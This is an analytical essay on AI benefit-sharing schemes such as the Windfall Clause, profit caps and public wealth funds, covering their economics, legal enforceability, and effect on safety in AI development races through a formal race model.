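# Windfall Clauses, Profit Caps and Benefit Sharing in AI, and Whether They Change How Companies Compete

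## What the profit-motive objection says and how to test it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means any arrangement that gives part of the gains from AI to people other than a company's investors and staff. Several heads of companies that build the most capable systems say AI may come to do much of the work people now do for wages. If it does, a large part of the world's income could flow to the owners of a few firms. Executives, academics and politicians have proposed various schemes to spread that income more widely.

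Some schemes are promises. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a set share of its profits if they ever became extremely large. A profit cap limits an investor's return to a multiple of the money invested. OpenAI once pledged to pass everything above a hundredfold return to its nonprofit. In an interview for This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that no mechanism obliged the nonprofit to share the money with anyone. Other schemes rely on stock ownership. That nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns part of OpenAI's for-profit company and appoints its board. A public wealth fund would hold company shares for a whole population and spend or pay out the returns. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests such a fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to require AI companies to contribute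 to one through what Fortune (2026) described as a one-time 50 percent tax on each company's stock, paid in shares.

The profit-motive objection, raised by critics on the left, is that sharing AI profits doesn't address the underlying problem because it doesn't change who owns the companies or why they race. A race here is competition in which developers gain by being first, which tempts them to spend less time or money on safety.

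The best-known version of this thought comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. In a 2017 essay, reported in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), he argued that Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine a ruthless superintelligent machine because they run their own firms ruthlessly. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that this resemblance doesn't show that such a machine will never exist, just as the resemblance between fusion plants and stars doesn't show that fusion plants will never exist. That seems right, but the profit-motive objection needs only Chiang's broader remark, from a 2021 interview quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use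 technology against us". In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he discussed AI developers who recommend a basic income, an unconditional regular payment to everyone. He liked the policy but distrusted their recommendation, because it let them make a problem worse and leave the government to clean up.

### Three claims that can be true or false separately

Chiang offers a diagnosis of capitalism and does not assess profit caps and windfall clauses individually. Applied to them, the objection consists of three claims, about ownership, incentives and politics.

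The ownership claim depends on the difference between income rights and control rights. Income rights entitle the holder to part of a company's profits or value. Control rights let the holder decide what the company does, for example by electing or removing its directors. An ordinary share usually carries both, but a scheme can grant one without the other. Noreena Hertz (2026), who leads research on AI at University College London's Policy Lab, describes AI executives' plans as a bargain in which "they keep the means of production" and everyone else gets an allowance. One of her examples is the American Equity Fund, proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which an annual tax of 2.5 percent on large companies and private land would fund a dividend for every American adult. The dividend would not come with a vote on what OpenAI builds. Hertz also argues that people whose ownership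 is already secure seldom volunteer to dilute it, so owners who promise to share later will have the least need to do so once the gains have arrived.

Sanders's plan escapes this criticism, at least on paper. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) distinguishes the plan's two aims, which are to provide money for the public and to give the government voting shares and board seats it could use to block harmful decisions. Evan Blake criticized the plan from further left in June 2026, on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site. He objected that the same executives would go on running the companies for profit, and that a government with half the shares would have a fiscal interest in keeping the share price up. His argument exposes a gap in the ownership claim as critics usually put it, because transferring control changes conduct only if the new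 controller wants something different from the old one.

The incentive claim is that companies would still have a large reward for being first after sharing their profits. Adam Booth (2025), a Marxist writer, argues that competition forces technology companies to put ever more money into AI because they expect the winner to take the whole market. If he is right, a company that must give away half of an enormous prize still has an enormous prize to chase. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), a less radical piece from Schneier on Security, blames the same incentives for the pace of development. It points out that companies constantly retrain their models at the largest possible scale because of market pressure, not because the technology requires it. It is doubtful that the winner would take the whole market. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition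 has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader discovers. But companies act on the prize they expect, so even a mistaken belief in a huge prize can drive a race.

Critics also suspect that promising to share its gains gives a company political cover for everything else it does. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) compares OpenAI's policy paper with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the company had lobbied the governor to veto. The bill called for outside audits and incident reports, and the paper recommends "auditing regimes" and "incident reporting". Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a single state making such rules. In any case, the episode shows inconsistency about regulation more than it shows what a company gains politically by promising money.

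*Extinction-level capitalism*, by Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in suits against AI companies, describes how the purchase might work. He expects people who depend on AI companies for basic goods to side with them against the government. He adds that a government with shares in these companies would have a conflict of interest in regulating them. The technology blog Werd I/O notes that the US administration changed course and supported the chipmaker Intel after taking a tenth of the company. But it also notes that Britain promoted electric cars despite earning a good deal of tax from fossil fuels, and that governments tightly restrict cigarettes even though they tax them. These cases suggest that a financial stake gives a government a reason to go easy on an industry, but that other considerations sometimes outweigh it.

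### People also race without profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its founders set it up to compete. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". By November, the plan was for a nonprofit whose board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has since published. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports a fear among the founders that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can.

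These founders entered a race because they were afraid of who would win it. Critics can fairly reply that the rival the founders feared belonged to a profit-seeking company, and that Altman's first email already proposed "startup-like compensation" for the nonprofit's staff. The case shows that removing shareholders from one competitor does not keep it out of the race, but it cannot show what would happen if no competitor had shareholders.

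Science gives cleaner evidence because the prize there is mostly credit. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules that records objective measures of each entry's quality. The structures with the most scientific promise attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster but less well. Kellogg Insight (2025) puts the difference in speed at two months for the most contested projects. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the low-quality structures up to standard would cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars, counting from the archive's founding in 1971. This race damages quality even though hardly any profit is at stake. But the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first, which gives some support to those who want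 to tame races.

States race too. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany began building its own. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* recounts that when a British official asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to slow down, he replied that it was "a question of national honour and dignity". Socialist writers acknowledge that such rivalry matters in AI. Anne Alexander's *The AI arms race* traces the industry's growth to competition between companies and between states, each feeding the other, and Booth says the great powers want AGI for military and intelligence advantage. Some people also want the technology for its own sake. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton saying that humans "should not resist succession" by machines.

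Still, money and ownership do affect what gets built. Schneier on Security contrasts the leading American laboratories with Chinese developers, who give away smaller and cheaper models with their government's encouragement, and with the Swiss public institutions that built a model called Apertus on existing public computers, using data licensed for the purpose. The Swiss example supports the critics, but Apertus was not an attempt to reach the frontier first, so it is little evidence of how OpenAI or Google would behave under public owners.

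Other motives weaken the objection, since a race with several causes would not stop if one of them went away. But they are hardly a defence of the schemes, because a cap on investors' returns does not affect the desire for fame or military advantage, or the fear that a rival will win.

### When a levy changes a company's choice

The core of the incentive claim is that a levy taking a fixed fraction of profit does not change which plan is most profitable for a company. Suppose a company chooses the plan with the highest profit, P, and the levy takes a fraction t, leaving it with (1 − t)P. Multiplying every plan's profit by the same positive number does not change their order, so the plan that maximises P also maximises (1 − t)P. The company therefore chooses the same plan as it would without the levy, but keeps less of the profit.

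The result holds only if the levy falls on profit and all costs are deductible. A project that brings in 10 billion dollars and costs 8 billion makes a profit of 2 billion. A 50 percent levy on that profit leaves the company 1 billion, so the project goes ahead. A 50 percent levy on revenue would leave only 5 billion to cover the 8 billion in costs, so the company would drop the project. The company must also be able to set its losses against the levy, or the levy will discourage risky plans more than safe ones.

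In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas (2026) reach the same result in a model of competing firms that replace workers with AI. Each automated job saves the firm an amount s. The laid-off worker spends less, which costs all N firms together an amount ℓ, but the firm that automated the job bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Jobs get harder to automate as the firm automates more of them, at a rate k. The firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the share that would maximize the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. With seven firms and illustrative values of 0.7 for s, 0.35 for ℓ and 1 for k, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, although both owners and workers would be better off at 35 percent. A 50 percent tax on profits halves both the gain and the loss from automating each further job, so the firm still stops at 65 percent. A basic income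 doesn't change the share either, because it adds the same amount to demand however many jobs any one firm cuts.

Giving workers a share of profits narrows the gap in this model, since they spend part of the money on the firms' products. But no firm would offer it voluntarily. If workers spend half of what they receive within the industry, a firm that gives away a dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales, and its six rivals get the rest of that spending. The model is about layoffs, not safety at AI developers, so only the algebra carries over. Yet AI companies have voluntarily promised to share, so either they care about something besides the profit they keep, or they expect to gain at least as much from the promise as they give up, perhaps through goodwill, recruits or gentler regulation.

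A levy whose rate rises with profit has a different effect. For example, a company might have to choose between a project certain to earn 20 billion dollars and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of earning 300 billion and a 90 percent chance of earning nothing. The table shows the profit the company can expect to keep, in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Safe project | Gamble | Better for the company |
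|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 20 | 30 | Gamble |
| 50 percent of all profit | 10 | 15 | Gamble |
| 50 percent of profit above 100 billion | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| Cap on profit at 100 billion | 20 | 10 | Safe project |

In the third row, the company keeps the first 100 billion from a successful gamble and half of the other 200 billion, for a total of 200 billion. A 10 percent chance of that is worth 20 billion. Any rate above 50 percent would make the safe project the better choice, because the safe project never reaches the threshold and only the gamble's winnings are subject to the levy. A donation schedule with rising rates can therefore discourage long shots in a way that a flat one cannot.

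Several changes to the assumptions would remove this effect. If the threshold is 500 billion, neither project ever reaches it, so the gamble is worth 30 billion again. The gamble is also worth 30 billion if the company values a dollar given away as highly as a dollar kept, so a cap influences a selfish company more than a generous one. The table also leaves out rivals, and a cap on the winner's profit does not protect a company that loses to one. If the company thinks a competitor is more than 50% likely to wipe out the market for the safe product, and the gamble's odds stay the same, the safe project is worth less than 10 billion and the gamble is the better choice even under the cap.

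### Four questions for each scheme

The objection can hold for some benefit-sharing schemes but not others. Four questions help to judge whether it applies to a particular scheme.

1. Does the scheme lower the reward for getting ahead? A flat share of profits does not change which plan pays best. A cap or a steeply rising rate can, provided that the company thinks it might reach the threshold and cares about the money it would lose.
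2. Does it narrow the gap between winning and losing? A company that expects ruin if a rival wins has a reason to hurry however little it may keep of its own victory. Giving the losers a share of the winner's gains would weaken that reason. Giving the same money to charity might not.
3. Does it move control rights, and to whom? Dividends and donations leave the directors in place. Votes and board seats may not, but a new controller who profits from the race, or who wants to win it for reasons of state, may run it just as hard.
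4. Has the company behaved differently from its rivals? Differences could show in how long it tests a model before release, how much it spends on safety, or whether it holds back when a competitor moves.

Theory can help a lot with the first two questions, and legal documents will usually answer the third. The effect on conduct is harder to judge. Cautious companies may be more likely to adopt a voluntary scheme, so if an adopter behaves differently from its rivals, the cause could be its founders' temperament rather than the scheme. Hill and Stein could compare scientists who did the same kind of work but had different stakes in being first. The AI industry has only a few leading companies, which differ in many ways, so the closest equivalent is a company that adopts a limit on profit and later drops it.

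## The Windfall Clause, a promise to donate extreme profits

The Windfall Clause started as a brief suggestion in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that people should build machines far more capable than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity, but he thought companies could still profit from them. A company could pay its shareholders as usual until its annual profits reached a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars, and share any profits above that with everyone.

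Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, liked the idea but did little with it at first. They were unsure whether company directors could lawfully promise away so much of their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe looked into the question as an intern there in the summer of 2018 and concluded that directors could, as he recalled in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) then turned the suggestion into a full proposal. OpenAI helped fund the work, and O'Keefe had joined the company by the time the report came out.

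The promise would be a contract that applied in any year when a company's profits were enormous relative to the world economy. Universities and governments could sign too, but O'Keefe and colleagues focus on private companies because those lead AI development. The other party to the contract, which they call the distributor, would receive the money and use it for the common good. They leave the distributor's form open, and their suggestions include a fund whose expert managers give grants to the most cost-effective projects, a fund that pays teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

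### How much a company would owe

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes. It works like income tax brackets, except that the brackets are percentages of world output, because nobody knows how much AI will enlarge the economy, and a trillion-dollar profit may look modest by 2060. Profit means the combined pre-tax income of the company and its subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues give the rates in the table below only as an illustration, and O'Keefe has said he would be very surprised if they turned out to be right. The last column is calculated from the rates.

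| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 to 100 percent | 50 percent | 47 percent |

In the paper's main example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when world output is forecast to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

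When O'Keefe and colleagues made their calculations, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company with enough profit to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of world output. The largest technology companies have since crossed the first threshold. World output in 2025 was about 117 trillion dollars, so the 1 percent rate would have started at a profit of 117 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about 159 billion before tax that year, and in their 2025 financial years Apple earned about 133 billion and Microsoft about 124 billion. Alphabet would have owed roughly 420 million dollars, Apple 160 million and Microsoft 70 million.

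These are small sums for such companies. Alphabet's payment would have been about a quarter of 1 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues set the 1 percent rate close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, so that signatories would get used to paying, and distributors to spending, while the amounts were small. The 20 percent rate would have started at 1.17 trillion dollars in profit. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* noted that even the most profitable company in the world was hundreds of billions of dollars short of that.

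### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues appeal mostly to companies' self-interest. The promise could please customers and help with hiring, since researchers at Google and Microsoft have protested against their employers' more controversial projects. The paper cites an estimate that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay wages 38 percent lower than companies with a poor one. The effect is probably much smaller for AI researchers, whom rivals are always trying to hire away.

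The promise might also make governments hesitate to tax a company heavily or seize it, which they would want to do if it earned several percent of the world's income while many people were losing their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

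This is close to what critics on the left suspect. O'Keefe and colleagues write that if companies sign, people "who expect to benefit if they succeed" might pressure governments not to interfere with them, and present this as a reason to sign. Butterick, the lawyer suing AI companies, describes much the same mechanism as a danger. Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation.

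On the other side of the ledger is the cost, which O'Keefe and colleagues estimate for a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching the 5 trillion dollars of their example. From 2060 onwards, it would owe 488.12 billion every year for ever. Money owed in the distant future is less of a burden than money owed now, so they reduce each payment by 10 percent for every year of delay. In billions of dollars, the calculation is

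0.01 × 488.12 × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) ≈ 0.649

or 649 million dollars. But the usual way to discount at 10 percent a year is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.909. The difference is small in any one year and large after 41 of them:

0.01 × 488.12 × (1/1.1^41 + 1/1.1^42 + 1/1.1^43 + …) ≈ 1.08

The corrected expected cost is therefore about 1.08 billion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their own figure with the largest corporate cash donations of 2015, the 414 million (in 2010 dollars) given by the drug company Gilead Sciences, and conclude that signing would cost only 60 percent more. The corrected cost is 2.6 times Gilead's donations. The promise still looks cheap, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, while the 1.08 billion covers every future year.

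The clause looks cheap mainly because the windfall is unlikely and far off. If the same payments began after 10 years instead of 41, a 1 percent chance of owing them would cost about 21 billion dollars, and a 10 percent chance about 207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a company that expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

It would also have a weaker legal case for doing so. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American ones are, may give to charity if they reasonably believe the gift serves the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, as it would judge an award of stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at 100 million dollars, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options from which he later made more than 5.3 billion.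 Nobody thinks the options' value in 2013 made the 2005 award improper. The argument seems sound for a company with remote prospects of extreme profits. But O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a company very close to AGI probably couldn't justify signing to its shareholders, so a company that doesn't sign early very likely never will.

### How much it would change competition

Chiang, Hertz and Butterick were objecting to other schemes, but their objection also fits the Clause well. O'Keefe and colleagues concede the part about control, saying they "largely avoid discussing who ought to control advanced AI" and concentrate on who ought to benefit. They do consider paying the distributor in stock instead of cash, but they would make the stock nonvoting to avoid legal complications.

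The trust for all humanity that they sketched might gain control by using its money to buy the company or its AI from the shareholders. But it would have little money until the company had made its fortune, and by then the race would probably be over. They also considered a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone votes. This would spread control from the beginning, but they thought it would be extremely expensive and that directors would fight it. Directors can accept the Clause more easily, partly because it leaves them in charge.

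The Clause also deliberately leaves most of the reward for winning in place. O'Keefe and colleagues require that "a signatory should always be better off at higher profit levels", since otherwise a company near a threshold would have a reason to hide its profits. In the 2060 example, the company keeps $4.51 trillion of its $5 trillion in profits.

Because its rates rise with profit, the Clause makes a gamble on a windfall slightly less attractive relative to a safe project. For a company that cares only about the money it keeps, the Clause reduces the value of a gamble on that 5 trillion by a little under 10 percent. If the safe project would never reach the first threshold, the Clause changes the company's choice only when the gamble would otherwise be better by less than about 11 percent. The effect largely disappears for a company already well inside the 20 percent bracket, because the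 Clause then works like a flat levy on any further profit. Whether the donations could make a race safer by leaving the losers better off is a separate question.

Economists have the opposite worry, that the Clause would discourage innovation too much. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such high profits are too unlikely to weigh heavily in a company's plans, and that under their rates a signatory always keeps at least half of any additional profit. This reply is reasonable, but it also supports the critics on the left, because a promise too remote to discourage investment probably won't discourage companies from rushing either.

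O'Keefe and colleagues also say that a little less innovation might be acceptable, because innovation can harm the public and the Clause would make companies bear some of that cost. In the comments on *FHI Report*, a summary of the proposal posted on a forum for effective altruists, a former equity analyst who writes as Larks objected that being very profitable is not itself a harm. A carbon tax discourages pollution because it charges for pollution, whereas a charge on profit falls equally on careful and reckless companies. O'Keefe agreed that the Clause was not the best tool for making companies bear the cost of harm, but compared it to a fuel tax that pays for roads, which tracks wear and tear only roughly. The comparison seems too generous if the aim is to make companies race less, because testing models for longer lowers a company's bill only if it also lowers its profit.

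Larks also gave an example of how the Clause might discourage investment. A project that returns 20 percent before tax would return only 5 percent after a corporate tax of 25 percent and a donation of 50 percent, and the company would probably drop it. But the 50 percent rate applies only to profit above a tenth of world output. At the lower donation rate of 20 percent, on the same assumptions, the project would return 11 percent. O'Keefe accepted that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent but said its benefits were probably greater.

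### Investors who prefer a company that hasn't signed

A more serious problem is that investors might move their money to companies that have not signed. O'Keefe described this to the Future of Life Institute as a contest between nice companies and less nice ones. If only the nice companies sign, the less nice ones can offer investors better returns, and the Clause makes it more likely that one of the less nice companies wins. He and his colleagues call the concern valid and say the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

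Their tentative solution is to let a signatory pay in stock and to give new investors a claim on the windfall that ranks ahead of the distributor's. Larks objected that a company can turn a payment in stock into a payment in cash by buying back its own shares, so the form of payment makes little difference. Ranking ahead of the distributor matters in a bankruptcy, but a bankrupt company owes nothing under the Clause. Investors care about how much of the profit they will eventually get, and a fixed donation reduces that amount however the company arranges its finances.

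The company could exempt new shares from the Clause. That would reassure new investors, but it would also let the company escape its obligation. Larks imagined three founders who sign the Clause and then raise money by repeatedly selling exempt shares, until the shares subject to the Clause make up about 1 percent of the company. They could then buy back that 1 percent. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured issuing a special class of stock on the day of signing and holding it in trust. The stock would be nearly worthless at the time and rank below all other stock. This would make the obligation visible to investors from the start, but it wouldn't make a signatory as profitable to invest in as an otherwise identical company that had promised nothing.

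The problem would shrink if every leading company signed, but that could raise competition law concerns, at least in Britain. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the Clause, warns that if companies publicly urged one another to sign, the competition authority might treat their promises as a coordinated practice that restricts competition. The promises would then be void, and the companies could be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. The analysis rates this as unlikely but still advises signatories not to publicize their promises loudly. Companies that followed this advice would earn very little goodwill, which is one of the main reasons to sign.

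### Taxes and political cover

Another worry is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the suspicion that the Clause would give companies political cover as a version of this objection. They reply that many good policies carry the same risk and that the Clause is worthwhile despite it. O'Keefe added in the interview that a legally binding promise is less open to the charge than an empty one. This answers the complaint that companies are only pretending to be generous, but not the worry about political cover, because a company that really will pay has, if anything, a better case for asking regulators to leave it alone.

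O'Keefe and colleagues support taxes on windfall profits and point out that a private contract can't stop a government from imposing one. They would even let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause. They argue for a donation mainly because national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them, whereas a body distributing donations could help people anywhere. They also think it is easier to persuade a handful of companies than to pass a new tax.

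Larks noticed that O'Keefe and his coauthors tell companies the Clause may spare them higher taxes and tell everyone else that it is no substitute for taxation. O'Keefe replied that the Clause does not legally prevent taxation but probably makes it less likely. The two messages are consistent, but his reply implies that some of the money the Clause raises would replace tax revenue, and voters would have less say over how that money was spent.

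### Making a signatory pay

All of this assumes that a signatory would keep its word. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a 2020 critique that Cullen O'Keefe (2022) posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. He argued that a company with 11 trillion dollars in annual profit could rationally spend up to 10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the Clause for a single year. The contract's drafters would have to anticipate the company's tricks long beforehand, on a budget of perhaps 10 million dollars, a millionth of what the company could spend.

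Leike could find no legal precedent for such a disparity in spending. When American states sued the tobacco companies and won 206 billion dollars, the states' legal fees exceeded 8 billion. At a ratio of a million to one, the companies would have had about 8,000 dollars for their defence. In the McLibel case, McDonald's sued two campaigners over a leaflet. The campaigners spent about 30,000 pounds and the company reportedly spent several million, a ratio of less than a thousand to one, and the European Court of Human Rights still ruled the trial unfair.

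Leike said that his numbers were made up, and they are too high for the illustrative rates. With world output at its 2025 level, a company earning 11 trillion dollars would owe about 2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend 10 trillion avoiding the bill. But that only lowers the ratio to 200,000 to one, and there are better reasons to think he exaggerates. A commenter, Brad West, pointed out that more money stops helping once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence. The beneficiaries would also have trillions at stake and could spend heavily if they could raise the money. O'Keefe would make the developer pay its opponents' legal costs and name one or a few recipients, because billions of separate beneficiaries would struggle to organize a lawsuit. Ideally, he would turn the promise into a financial security, which a holder could enforce more easily.

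These measures work best once the profits exist and the dispute is over money the company owes. A company that expects a windfall might do better to break the contract before then, while nobody can prove what the promise is worth. Lawyers call a breach efficient when it costs less than performing the contract. For example, if keeping the promise would cost 500 billion dollars, and breaking it carries a 30 percent chance of paying 100 billion in damages, the expected cost of breaking it is only 30 billion.

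Such a low price is plausible under English law. English courts base damages for a lost opportunity on how likely it was to succeed, but they ignore chances they consider remote and speculative. A judge may well take that view of the claim that a company is about to earn 1 percent of world output, particularly if the company denies it. Courts can also order a party to keep its promise, but they usually refuse if money would be an adequate remedy or if the promise was a pure gift. *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists the lack of valuable remedies as a problem with no easy fix.

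Selling the technology early is probably the most tempting way to avoid the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale would gain shareholders nothing, because the price counts as profit and the company would owe a share of it under the Clause. This is true if the price reflects the technology's value. But suppose a few insiders know that a small division is about to make a breakthrough. The company could sell the division cheaply to another firm in return for shares in that firm, and give those shares to its own shareholders. The recorded profit would be small, the shareholders would still own part of the future windfall, and an English court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

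A general duty to act in good faith might cover a seller who did this on purpose. American contract law implies such a duty, but English courts rarely do, and when the Court of Appeal last considered a clause that expressly required good faith, it read the clause narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends spelling out forbidden conduct in the contract and notes that a British company could also choose foreign law to govern it. The paper is about English law, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue fairly carefully that American courts would uphold the promise. But an early sale could be hard to detect or prove in any country.

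Even a well-written contract may not be enforceable if the signatory becomes powerful enough. A company that owed trillions would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest, among other things, giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that this problem is much wider than the Clause, since people will want agreements made before AGI to remain binding afterwards. The problem also applies to taxes and regulations, but the Clause is more exposed than most arrangements because it requires nothing substantial until the signatory has become that powerful.

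### What has happened since 2020

When the proposal came out, O'Keefe planned to discuss it further with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry body. He thought OpenAI's profit cap was already similar to the Clause in many ways. Nearly five years later, in late 2024, the Future of Life Institute still described the Clause as a proposed mechanism and named no company that had signed it.

Like the Windfall Clause, a recent promise by Anthropic includes the idea of giving more as a company succeeds. In October 2026, the company pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). According to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If stockholders approve, the fund would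 get its first shares without waiting for a windfall. But the board would decide whether to make the later gifts, and the Clause is meant to take that decision away from a board that has just become very rich.

Most of the later work has focused on who would receive the money. The idea of a trust for everyone came out of O'Keefe's work with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute. O'Keefe suggested dividing it into many smaller trusts, perhaps one for every 100,000 people, because a single trust with 8 billion beneficiaries would be hard to manage. The institute then studied how to set up such a trust and, in late 2024, was turning the project into a separate nonprofit called the Windfall Trust. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the plan was to hold the donated assets on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest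 people.

The Windfall Trust has since broadened its aims. In its newsletter, Deric Cheng describes it as a nonprofit "dedicated to guiding society through the AI economic transition". In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the Trust presents a collection of policies for responding to economic disruption from AI and offers to help governments prepare national plans. Governments can act on this advice even if no company signs a Windfall Clause.

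## Whether a windfall clause would make an AI race safer

The Windfall Clause might make losing an AI race less painful, though it would hardly make winning less attractive. A company has less reason to cut corners to beat a rival if the rival's profits will pay for things the company values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this idea by adding the Clause to the mathematical model of a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

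### The race without a clause

In the model, several companies compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, which measures how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

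A company values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here covers anything that makes losing worse than winning, including lost profits, and not just hatred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries, uses the same parameter and calls it the size of the winner's advantage.

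Suppose that all the companies know each other's capabilities. The most capable one, the leader, wants to be as safe as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it. If the leader is ahead by L in capability and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − L. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − L to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays behind as long as

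s − L ≤ (1 − e)s, which means that s ≤ L/e.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. The leader still wins, but the risk of being overtaken makes it accept a 60 percent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more could be completely safe and still win.

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous. So do additional companies, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information can also increase the danger. Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows any capability, even its own, the formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk is 19 percent if each knows only its own capability and 23 percent if both know both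 capabilities. A company that can see a rival close behind knows that cutting safety is in its interest. Without that information, it has to allow for the possibility that a small cut would make no difference.

### Adding the clause

Bova and colleagues have the winner donate a share T of its prize. They introduce donation enmity, d, to measure how much a company discounts donated money relative to profits it keeps. It ranges from 0, where the company values the two equally, to 1, where the donation is worth nothing to it. They assume d is the same for every company, whichever of them wins.

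A company that wins safely now gets (1 − T) + T(1 − d), or 1 − Td. A company whose rival wins safely gets (1 − T)(1 − e) + T(1 − d), because it still resents the profits the rival keeps but may like what the donation pays for. The runner-up compares overtaking with staying behind, as before, and the leader's safety becomes L divided by

e(1 − T)/(1 − Td).

This expression is the effective enmity. The leader behaves exactly as it would if there were no clause and enmity were this low. The table applies the formula to a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a pledge of half the prize. The last two columns give each company's expected payoff, accounting for the risk of disaster.

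| Arrangement | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Clause, d = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
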